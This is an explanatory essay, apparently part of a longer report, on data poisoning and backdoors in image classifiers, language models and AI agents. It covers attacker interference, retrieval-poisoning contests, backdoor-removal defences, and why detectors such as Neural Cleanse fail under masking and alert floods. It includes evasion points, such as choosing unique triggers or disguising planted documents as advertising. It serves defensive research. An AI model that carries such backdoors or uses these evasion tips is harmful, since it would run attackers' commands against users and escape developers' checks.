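In conventional hacking, suspected state hackers have used criminals' malware to reach their own targets. In January 2023 the security company Mandiant described an operation it suspected was the work of Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russia's security service. The hackers re-registered expired internet domains that had been used to send instructions to Andromeda, a common piece of malware that criminals had spread years earlier. Infected computers were still contacting these domains, so the hackers could survey the victims and install spying software on selected machines in Ukraine. Mandiant warned that defenders sorting through many alerts may overlook old malware like this.

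A targeted attack on a model could benefit from the same habit. If a developer's staff have seen thousands of promotional pages, they may dismiss a suspicious group of documents as more promotion. But Turla also used the criminals' access to computers that were already infected. Anyone can publish poisoned web pages without such access. The closest equivalent to an infected computer in AI would be an assistant's memory in which a company has already planted an instruction to trust its website.

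A model is also harder to investigate than an infected computer. On the computer, Andromeda and the spying software are separate programs, which an analyst can analyse separately. A model's weights mix what it learned from millions of documents, so finding a bias towards a brand wouldn't lead an analyst to a backdoor planted by someone else.

None of the investigations of Pravda, Glassbridge, the Social Design Agency or Chinese state media attributes a backdoor in a deployed model to a state. This doesn't show that no state has planted one, because the researchers weren't looking for backdoors. They asked models about politics or had them complete known articles, and neither test would trigger a backdoor that makes a coding agent run a malicious command. Anyone who found such a backdoor would still have to connect it to a government. Viginum could trace Pravda through a company that ran its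 websites, but whoever planted a backdoor could delete the pages once a crawler had collected them. Investigators would then depend on archived copies and any records the hosting companies had kept.

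## Do several attackers on one system weaken each other?

If planted content of any kind interfered with other planted content, a web full of marketing would unintentionally protect models from backdoors. In early experiments with image classifiers, attackers did thwart each other. Later experiments, including one on language models, found that several backdoors could work in the same model with little loss.

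*Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who trains a classifier on images pooled from many contributors, some of them attackers who don't coordinate. Each attacker adds a private pattern of random coloured pixels to some images and gives those images a false label, such as the digit 2. The attack succeeds if the trained classifier gives that label to a new image with the pattern.

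In *Backdoors Stuck at the Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) report that attackers on the same system weaken each other, an effect they call backfiring. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the first attacker succeeded 95.3% of the time alone, 55.0% with one rival, 24.4% with two and 11.6% with three. Random guessing among the ten digits would succeed about 10% of the time. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and across a wide range of setups, including some in which the attackers cooperated.

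In a second paper, *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) explain that when attacks backfire, the classifier labels triggered images at random, so its accuracy on them stays low. Accuracy on clean MNIST images also fell, from 96.1% with one attacker to 68.1% with 100.

### Fewer images each, or real interference?

The defender always supplied 40% of the pool, and the attackers shared the other 60% equally, however many there were. Each attacker put the trigger on 20% of their own images. With $n$ attackers, the share of the pool that carried any one attacker's trigger was therefore

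$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{n}$$

or 12% for a lone attacker and 3% for each of four. Every new rival reduced the others' dose, so the fall in success could be simple dilution. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a classifier with one attacker who held 3% of the pool and no rivals, and they report no such test.

Two variations with five attackers give some indication of whether attackers weaken each other. The "poison rate" in these tests sets what share of an attacker's images carry the trigger, how large an area the trigger covers and how densely it fills that area. Raising the rate therefore both adds triggered images and makes the trigger more visible.

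| Attackers | Share of the pool with one attacker's trigger | First attacker's success, MNIST | First attacker's success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 55.0% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 24.4% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 3% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, the first at double the poison rate | 4.8% (first attacker) | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| 5, all at a poison rate of 90% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 7.2% |

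Dilution can't explain the last row, in which each attacker had almost as many triggered images as the lone attacker but nearly always failed. At 90%, random pixels cover most of each triggered image, and all five attackers wanted the same label, so a classifier that had learned to call any noisy image "2" would have satisfied all of them. Oddly, this one called triggered images "2" less often than chance. The researchers argue that the triggers dilute one another as signs of the target label, but that doesn't explain a rate below chance.

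In the row above it, the first attacker did far better on MNIST with 4.8% of the pool and four rivals than with 6% and one rival. A more visible trigger seems to have mattered more than the number of rivals.

The best evidence of real interference comes from a comparison that kept the dose the same and changed only the attackers' goals. On MNIST, two attackers who wanted the same label succeeded 49% of the time on average, and two who wanted different labels succeeded 30% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 53% and 38%. This is probably because the classifier partly confuses the two patterns, which hurts the attackers only if the patterns are meant to produce different labels, such as "1" and "2".

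The exact numbers deserve little weight. The paper reports average success rates of both 13% and 48% for what appears to be the same setup, four attackers on CIFAR-10 with a shared target. Each attacker's trigger is random, so some sets of triggers may have been much stronger than others.

### Triggers that coexist

Ten triggers can work in one classifier. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested ten kinds of trigger from earlier research, ranging from a single altered pixel to a slight warping of the whole image. They put each trigger in a separate 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. When all the triggers had the same target, they succeeded 98.5% of the time on average. When the target labels were random, the average was 86.4%. Each trigger had less than half the share of the training data that each of Datta and colleagues' five attackers had, and nine rivals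 instead of four.

Li and colleagues also kept all ten triggers and reduced the dose, which is roughly what the earlier study had left out. With a shared target, average success fell from 98.5% with 500 images per trigger to 82.9% with 50 and 33.3% with 10. So dilution alone can greatly reduce success, but at much lower doses than in the backfiring experiments. Some triggers tolerate dilution far better than others. With 10 images, the strongest still worked 90.3% of the time and the weakest 1.8%. The researchers attribute such failures to weak triggers rather than to triggers overwriting one another.

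Overwriting did occur when the researchers trained a classifier on one trigger and then continued training it on the others in turn. The single-pixel trigger worked 91.9% of the time at first, 41.0% after the second trigger was added and 2.5% after the third. A later attack could also restore an earlier one. A checkerboard trigger's success rate had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when the researchers added a trigger with a similar pixel pattern.

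Pretraining a language model on one shuffled corpus of text from many sources resembles the case in which the triggers are introduced together and mostly coexist. Marketing and backdoor documents that are on the web at the same time would usually enter training this way. Overwriting would be more likely if one attacker poisoned the pretraining data and another poisoned the fine-tuning data.

Having several backdoors also made the classifier harder to inspect, so the attackers unintentionally helped hide each other's backdoors. Many detectors look for a "shortcut", a label the classifier will give to almost any image after a small change. If ten triggers lead to ten different labels, no single label stands out. Li and colleagues tested four detection methods, and all of them performed poorly when the triggers had varied targets. None of the removal methods they tried completely eliminated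 any of the ten triggers.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled comparison on language models in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify text, for example to judge whether a film review was positive. The triggers were "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". Each appeared in 150 examples with false labels, or 3% of the training data, whether it was used alone or with the other two.

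In Meta's Llama 3.2, the trigger "James Bond" worked 89.5% of the time alone and 88.2% with the other two triggers present. Across all three models and all three triggers, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points. The baseline is about 20%, which is how often "Tom Jerry", a phrase the researchers had not planted, produced the wrong label.

Triggers that resembled each other made each other stronger. When the researchers trained a model on "James Bond" alone, the word "James" by itself worked 42.7% of the time. After they added two triggers that the model represents in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar", it worked 70.9% of the time. An attacker could therefore benefit from another attacker's backdoor if the model represents their triggers similarly.

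This experiment used only three triggers, far fewer than the hundred attackers Datta and colleagues tried. All three caused the same kind of error, which is when one would expect the least conflict. But because the dose didn't change, the experiment is better evidence on interference than the falling numbers on MNIST. My best guess is that attackers who poison training data mostly don't weaken one another if each has a separate trigger and enough examples.

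### Competing for one answer

Retrieval is different because rivals can push each other out. A search system passes a limited number of pages to the model, and an answer to "Which console is better?" can usually name only one winner.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared seven published methods for planting documents that a question-answering system will retrieve and use in its answers. They tested each method alone, then ran contests in which two to seven attackers planted documents about the same question, each pushing a different wrong answer. They rotated the wrong answers among the attackers because some are easier to get a model to give.

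Most methods succeeded much less often in the contests than alone. The second-best method, a version of PoisonedRAG with access to the retrieval software's internals, fell from 84.2% to 12.3%, and ContentPoison fell from 36.0% to 0.8%. GASLITE was the exception, falling from 87.2% to 57.7%. The main difference was whether the system retrieved the attacker's documents at all. A score for retrieval, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.99 for GASLITE but fell from 0.98 to 0.18 for PoisonedRAG.

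A method's success alone was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against others. To rank the methods, the researchers gave each one a strength $\theta$, fitted so that the chance of method $i$ beating method $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and PoisonedRAG's was 0.11, so when exactly one of them succeeds, it should be GASLITE about 83% of the time. When each attacked alone, they were only three percentage points apart.

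Some of the collapse is arithmetic, because if four attackers want four different answers and only one can win, their average success rate can't exceed 25%, even if the system never gives the correct answer. A user cares more about how often any attacker wins. The seven methods' success rates in the contests average 13.7%. Multiplying this by the number of attackers in a typical contest gives a rough estimate of how often one of them won, which is about 61% if every group size from two to seven was equally common. By this estimate, competition made each attacker much weaker, but the system still gave a planted answer more than half the time.

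Such contests are common in marketing. Two bicycle brands that pay for rankings compete for the same answer, which may be one reason clients of the Chinese article network who published more were not named more often. A political operation that wanted to change an assistant's bicycle recommendation would have to outdo the brands. But states and criminals can choose questions that no company wants to answer. An attacker who plants false instructions for one company's internal software has no commercial rivals, and neither does a propagandist writing about a village that few other sources cover.

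The attackers in the experiment also have more access than a marketing agency normally has. Some of the methods, including the PoisonedRAG version above, use the internals of the retrieval software to tune their documents. Agencies that have to guess how a search engine ranks documents might interfere with each other more or less than these methods did.

### Planting a backdoor to remove one

Some defenders have tried to use interference between backdoors as a defense. Datta and colleagues had the defender simulate attackers by adding random triggers to 60% of its own images while keeping the true labels, which taught the classifier to ignore unusual pixel patterns. A lone attacker's success rate on MNIST fell from 96.3% to 2.0%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 96.1% to 82.6%.

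*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for language models. It is meant for defenders who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger or its effect. In the paper's main example, an attacker has fine-tuned a model to begin its answers with "Aha" in response to the phrase "Current year: 2024". The defender works in two stages.

The first stage is to plant two more backdoors. The defender trains the model to reply "What can I say" whenever it reads "Make life better" or the nonsense word "Ahihihihihi". Training minimises

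$$L = L_{\text{inj}} + \alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$$

The first term is the model's error on clean examples and on examples with the two new triggers. The second is the distance between the model's internal states when it reads one new trigger and when it reads the other, so reducing it makes those states more similar. The number $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale.

This formula doesn't include the attacker's trigger. But when the researchers plotted the model's final-layer states, "Current year: 2024" had moved close to the two new triggers. It also now tended to produce the defender's reply instead of the attacker's. They think the strong new training signal overwrites the old answer, and they call the result backdoor aggregation.

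In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when it reads the two known triggers. Because the attacker's trigger now produces the same reply as the known ones, this training also mostly restores normal answers to the attacker's trigger.

This method reduced the average attack success rate from over 94% to 4.41% in tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used triggers of a word, a phrase or a paragraph. Accuracy on the test task stayed within about half a percentage point of that of the best competing method. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left average attack success at 41% in one model and around 90% in the other two. The method also worked on backdoors that attackers had added through human-feedback training or by editing the model's weights directly.

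Another test supports the idea that the backdoors come to rely on the same parts of the model. Language models contain many components called attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model draws on. Before the defence, disabling one head in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average. After the defender planted the new backdoors, disabling one head reduced it by 94%. The most important layer had also moved from the 18th to the 4th, where the new backdoors were.

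In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) plant the defender's triggers earlier, in the instruction data that the attacker has already poisoned. They use four short strings, such as "mn", each followed by a fixed run of random words, and then use 128 clean examples to break the association. For a backdoor that made models abusive, the attack's success rate fell from between 49% and 96% to below 1% in both of the larger models they tested. Their method did more damage to ordinary ability. On one trigger, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answered 83.5% of ordinary instructions properly after the attack and 78.0% after the defence, compared with 90.4% for a model that had never been poisoned.

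### How far removal spreads

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked when removing one backdoor also removes others. They put eight backdoors into six models from three families. Each backdoor was triggered by a sequence of three rare words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" switched the model's output to French. The other triggers switched the output to German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

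To remove a backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text that followed unchanged. They removed one backdoor at a time and tested all the others. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged.

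The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent in every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and in the Llama model they still worked nearly every time. Even removing Bob didn't reliably remove Alice, or vice versa. The researchers suggest that producing one exact sentence relies on broader or more robust mechanisms in the model than changing the style of the text that follows.

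They also found a way to measure why removal spreads in some cases. For each removal $i$, they recorded how much each component of the model changed its response to a given trigger, which gives a list of numbers $\bar d_i$. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences between their lists:

$$D_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

If removing German changed the model in nearly the same way as removing French, the distance was small and the French backdoor usually disappeared. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success was 0.88 to 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). Backdoors kept working until the distance fell below a certain point, then failed quickly.

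Two of the six models had learned their French and German backdoors during their original pretraining, the stage that web poisoning would affect. In the larger of these, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing a lower-case backdoor added later weakened both. So the effect of removing one backdoor can spread to backdoors learned during pretraining. But all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words in the middle of normal text. The models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, which wouldn't help against a trigger such as a file path.

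*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used more varied triggers in an agent that carries out office and banking tasks. They included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a very formal style. When the agent encountered a trigger, it did something harmful, such as transferring money or deleting a folder of security keys.

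In 115 experiments, the researchers planted a defender's backdoor over an attacker's, and this step alone erased about 56% of the attackers' backdoors. In 15 cases the attacker's backdoor survived intact. In another 19, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead, which the researchers call rerouting. A defender who stopped after this step could easily make things worse if the planted action were also harmful.

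Unlearning the planted backdoor removed most of what was left of the original attack. When the researchers trained the agent to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. Training the agent to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action had the same result in 14 of 18 cases. One agent that they examined internally still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers after its behaviour had returned to normal. It is unclear whether later training could reactivate such a backdoor.

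Attackers in this study also made each other's backdoors harder to erase. Planting a new backdoor erased only 36% of those installed in groups of two to four, compared with 56% of those installed alone. Training the agent to ignore the new backdoor's trigger still removed 19 of 21 backdoors. If a defender knew one of the original triggers and made the agent unlearn it, the other backdoors disappeared in 52 of 60 cases.

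It's hard to say how well these defences would work against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining, which made a coding agent run one particular command. The backdoor might resist them, because a fixed command is more like "MY NAME IS BOB" than like a switch to French. But Huang and colleagues' attacks were also specific actions, and nearly all of them disappeared. That agent had learned them in fine-tuning, however, and nobody has tried these defences on a malicious command learned from web text.

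### Would marketing have the same effect?

No published experiment seems to have trained a backdoor into a model alongside a large amount of promotional text. The closest work includes *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which describes a backdoor in models that produce both pictures and text. Some of the planted output promotes a product or brand, but that promotion is the attacker's own, so the experiment doesn't show how other people's promotional text would affect a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues planted both a product preference and a backdoor, but in different models.

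Without a direct test, the answer depends on what promotional text most resembles. Most of it has no trigger, and a model learns from it as it does from any other web page. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text without triggers, for as long as they trained the others, and this had no effect on the backdoors. Larger amounts might have some effect, since Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, but promotional text would have no more effect than news or recipes.

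Promotion might instead act like a weak backdoor whose trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses attacks in which planted instruction data makes a model give chosen outputs whenever a certain subject comes up. A thousand articles that praise one bicycle brand whenever they discuss road bikes could have a similar effect. Even so, the experiments with several triggers suggest that the brand's influence and an attacker's backdoor would coexist, because they have different triggers and the attacker's dose doesn't change.

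Other attackers' articles could lower the dose of poison only as a share of the corpus. If the Chinese network's 466,357 articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they would add about 0.005% to a training set of 10 trillion tokens. That is far too little to dilute the poison noticeably, even if a backdoor did depend on its share of the corpus.

The defences in this section work because someone trains the model to ignore a trigger. In Huang and colleagues' agents, planting without this training left over 40% of the original backdoors at least partly active. A marketer does only the planting and has no reason to pay for the training.

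A company's marketing might accidentally do the second stage if an attacker chose the company's name as the trigger. Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor with text in which nothing unusual followed the trigger, and the marketing would supply thousands of pages like this. The backdoor documents would then have to compete with those pages, as planted opinions compete with everything else written about Boeing. This would probably do little against Hu and colleagues' trigger, a file path, which advertisements rarely contain. An attacker worried about this could also pick a string that nobody else uses.

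A direct test would take fairly little compute at the size of the models Souly and colleagues used. Researchers could put the same 250 backdoor documents into three training sets of equal size. The rest of the first set would be ordinary web pages. In the second, promotional articles would replace some of those pages, and in the third, those articles would also contain the trigger. If the backdoor worked equally well in the first two models, marketing would offer no general protection. If it failed only in the third, the protection would come from innocent uses of the trigger, which developers could write themselves if they could guess the trigger.

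## Does a flood of spam make a rare attack harder to detect?

Even if marketing doesn't weaken a backdoor, it could make the backdoor harder to find. Many detectors look for whatever differs most from the rest, and they can fail when too much of the rest is also suspicious. Even a detector that works as designed can raise more alarms than anyone has time to check.

### When outliers become the baseline

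Suppose an image classifier chooses between ten classes, and a detector gives each class a score. A low score suggests that a backdoor leads to that class. In an invented example, the scores are 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 107 and 110. The 20 is clearly too low, and a common way to make this precise is to calculate an anomaly index for each score $x$:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|x - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

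Here $m$ is the median score, and MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median distance between the scores and $m$. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. A score with an index above 2 counts as an outlier. In this example the median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the index for a score of 20 is 80/7.4, or about 11. No other score has an index above 1.4.

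Now suppose six of the ten classes have backdoors. Their scores are 17, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and the four clean classes score 95, 99, 102 and 106. The median drops to 23 while the MAD stays at 5. The lowest score now has an index of 0.8, so none of the six looks low. This effect is called masking, and it happens when there are enough outliers to shift the baseline toward themselves.

The four clean classes now have indexes of nearly 10 or more. Statisticians call this swamping, where bad data distorts the baseline so much that good data looks like the outlier. A detector that flags only low scores would ignore the clean classes too and report no backdoor. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes the same two effects when fitting a line. Extreme points pull the line towards themselves and stop looking extreme, while ordinary points end up far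 from it.

Using the median already helps a lot. Suppose a detector used the mean and standard deviation on ten classes, and every clean class scored 100. A single score of 20 would be 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, but two scores of 20 would each be 1.9 below it, so a cutoff of 2 would miss both. The median rule still works with four low scores out of ten and fails at five. In simulations reported in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was worse when the outliers were close together, and it affected robust tests less.

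Marketing is unlikely to cause masking across a whole training set. A million promotional documents are 0.1% of a billion, far too few to move the median. Promotional documents could move the median on a narrow subject, such as a product category that hardly anyone writes about without being paid. An attacker whose trigger is one company's file path doesn't need marketers to cause masking, because she may have written nearly all the documents that contain the path. A detector that compares those documents with one another would then treat hers as normal.

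### Seven backdoors in one classifier

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested how well existing defences cope with several backdoors at once. The researchers put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 and six into GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 categories. The triggers included a checkerboard patch, a single pixel, faint stripes and blended noise. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried more than one trigger. Poisoned images made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB.

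The classifiers learned every attack to some degree. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on average on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% on the traffic signs. The weakest, the single pixel on CIFAR-10, succeeded 35.0% of the time. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 91.8%, compared with an average of 91.9% when the researchers used one attack at a time.

On the traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger succeeded 1.0% of the time alone and 93.1% of the time alongside the other attacks. The researchers suspect that the checkerboard patch, which was in the same corner, made the classifier more sensitive to that corner. On CIFAR-10, the other attacks had the opposite effect, reducing the same trigger's success rate from 67.1% to 35.0%.

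Alex and colleagues then tested six existing defences and their new one, BaDLoss. The table shows the average attack success rate when the attacks came one at a time and together.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one at a time | CIFAR-10, together | Traffic signs, one at a time | Traffic signs, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
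| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency Analysis | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Frequency Analysis was less effective on CIFAR-10 than its results suggest, because it discarded so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as random guessing. Spectral Signatures left the classifier usable, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the traffic signs, all six older defences did worse against the attacks together than against one attack at a time, partly because the single-pixel attack had started to work.

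Neural Cleanse is the defence most likely to have been affected by masking. For each class, it finds the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class, then uses the median rule described above to look for unusually small patches. On CIFAR-10, seven of the ten classes had backdoors, and the results with Neural Cleanse were identical to those with no defence, so it apparently removed nothing. Alex and colleagues suggest that when enough classes have backdoors, the median patch is so small that no class looks anomalous.

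This explanation doesn't fit the traffic signs well. Only six of the 43 classes had backdoors, so the median patch should still have been about the size of a clean class's. Yet Neural Cleanse again removed nothing, although it had cut four of the six attacks to below 1% when each was used alone. Having several backdoors must also have disrupted it in some other way.

### A baseline that attackers can't move

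BaDLoss compares how a classifier learns each training image with how it learns images known to be clean. The defender mixes 250 of these clean images into the training data and trains the classifier for 30 passes through it. After each pass, the defender records the loss on every image, which measures how wrong the classifier is about it, and these losses form a curve for each image. An image with a conspicuous trigger may become easy much sooner than an ordinary photograph, while one with a faint trigger may stay hard for longer. Some earlier methods looked only for images that were learned unusually fast, but BaDLoss flags images with any unusual curve.

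The anomaly score of image $i$ is its average distance from the trusted curves most like its own:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in N_i} \lVert c_i - g \rVert$$

Here $c_i$ is the image's loss curve and $N_i$ contains the 50 trusted curves nearest to $c_i$. The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest. Attackers can't change which images the defender trusts, however many attackers there are.

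With all the attacks present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on the traffic signs, though one attack on each dataset still succeeded 33.5% and 49.3% of the time, respectively. Under the six other defences, the average success rates were 61.7% and 83.5%. The paper reports 64.48% and 84.28% because it includes the undefended classifier in those averages.

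The method achieves this by discarding many clean images. At most 10% of the images were poisoned, so at least three quarters of those it discarded were clean. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on the traffic signs. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may discard too many images from rare classes, and that an attacker who knows about it could design a trigger whose loss curves look normal.

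BaDLoss would be hard to use on a pretraining corpus. A language model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times, which is too few to give a 30-point loss curve. Discarding 40% of the text could also remove much of the corpus's material on obscure subjects, where planted text already has the least competition.

Another way to avoid masking is to judge each class by a fixed standard. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a test that finds the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel one image, then measures how often the same change works on other images. It usually doesn't work on them in a clean classifier, but in one with a backdoor, the change tends to resemble the trigger and works on most images. The paper shows mathematically why a rate above one half should indicate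 a backdoor, whatever the other classes look like. The rate ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 in nine classifiers with one to three backdoors each, and was at most 0.27 in three clean ones.

The method also worked on classifiers with only two classes, where both might have backdoors, leaving no normal class for comparison. It identified every target class in 239 of 250 classifiers with backdoors. The version for small patches raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean classifiers.

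*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) introduces TRIM, a newer image defence that reduced attack success from 91.56% to 3.45% with two triggers present, nearly as low as the 3.30% it achieved with one. The paper cautions that this doesn't guarantee protection against arbitrary combinations of triggers. But the results suggest that masking is a weakness of particular detectors, and that better ones can largely avoid it.

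### Deleting flagged text or investigating it

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter raises many false alarms. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, for computer security in 2000.

Here is an invented example. A training set has a billion documents, 250 of which an attacker planted to create a backdoor. A filter flags 90% of the targeted documents and 0.01% of clean text. That comes to 225 targeted documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so about 0.22% of the flags are correct. Now suppose that a million of the clean documents are replaced by commercial ones, and the filter flags half of them. The share of correct flags falls to about 0.04%:

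$$\frac{225}{225 + 99{,}900 + 500{,}000} \approx 0.0004$$

The filter still catches the same 225 targeted documents. Whether the marketing matters depends on what the developer does with the flags.

If software deletes everything the filter flags, the flood does little harm. The developer loses 0.06% of the corpus instead of 0.01%, and most of the extra loss is advertising. With or without the flood, 25 targeted documents remain. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks with four times as many documents failed at every model size.

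If people have to investigate each flag, the flood of marketing hides the attack. At one minute per document, reading everything flagged would take about 1,700 hours without the marketing and 10,000 hours with it, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. A developer would probably check only a sample. A reviewer who opened 1,000 flagged documents at random would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one targeted document without the marketing and a 31% chance with it, and would still have to recognise it.

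Deleting the documents protects the next model, but it can leave the developer unaware of the attack. If the developer deletes 225 targeted documents along with 600,000 others, nobody learns what the trigger was, who planted it, or whether an earlier model trained on the same pages. Someone has to investigate to answer those questions, and that takes much more work when there is so much marketing to sort through. Meanwhile, the attacker can try again with more documents.

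If the filter flags only 1% of the targeted documents because they don't look promotional, deleting the flagged text removes just two or three out of 250. An attacker who needed 250 to survive would have to publish only about 253.

| Targeted documents the filter flags | Commercial documents | Total flags | Correct flags | Targeted documents left after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | None | About 100,000 | 0.22% | 25 |
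| 90% | 1 million | About 600,000 | 0.04% | 25 |
| 1% | None | About 100,000 | 0.0025% | 247 or 248 |
| 1% | 1 million | About 600,000 | 0.0004% | 247 or 248 |

With the weaker filter, the flood makes each flag about six times less likely to be correct, but investigating the flags was already nearly hopeless. The main problem is that the filter can't recognise the attack. The developer might still think the filter is working well because it deleted half a million advertisements.

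Developers could also sort the flagged documents before anyone reads them. If software recognised 95% of the flagged commercial documents, perhaps from signs of coordination between accounts, and removed them from the queue, 0.18% of the remaining flags would be correct with the 90% filter. That share is nearly as high as it would be with no marketing. An attacker might respond by making her documents look like advertisements so that the software removed them too. This would help her only if the developer kept the advertisements in the training data.

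### What happens to overloaded analysts

Security teams have long faced a similar flood of alarms. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the team that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitoring produced 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114 (0.01%) came from successful attacks. At least 49% had harmless causes, such as the centre's security scans, and another 27% came from failed attacks. Software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the addresses responsible, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

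Of the 1,114 real alerts, 1,101 came from a single break-in. The first arrived at 3:44 am, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. In another incident, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised one alert on a day with nearly 25,000. Monitoring still detected it because the team had added rules for this behaviour after an earlier attack. A flood therefore doesn't have to hide a rare event if defenders know what to look for. However, four of the 11 successful attacks that the researchers examined between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so clearing the queue faster wouldn't have revealed them.

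Ranking the alerts is a compromise between deleting them all and reading them in random order. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored alerts using five cues, including severity, how rare that kind of alert was, and how many different kinds had recently come from the same machine or user. Across eight datasets, mostly from simulated networks, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone.

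If ranking worked equally well on the 600,000 flags in the invented example, the average targeted document would have about 48,000 false flags ahead of it, compared with 300,000 in random order. But not all of the ranking cues would carry over. One gives a higher score to alerts that accumulate around the same source, which could put an agency's mass-produced articles at the top of the list.

Experiments give mixed evidence about whether overload also makes people worse at recognising an attack they are looking at. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants processed 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This is called the prevalence effect: people become worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer.

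*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) found no significant drop in the share of attacks people caught when more of the alarms were false. Its 51 participants judged alarms about suspicious logins, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms still caught most of the attacks, but they took about 40% longer, and a median of only 33% of the alarms they passed on for investigation were real, compared with a median of 80% in the other group. The study suggests that people may start missing attacks only when real alarms are much rarer. In the invented example, more than 99% of the flags are false even before the marketing arrives, which is closer to Sawyer and Hancock's 1% condition.

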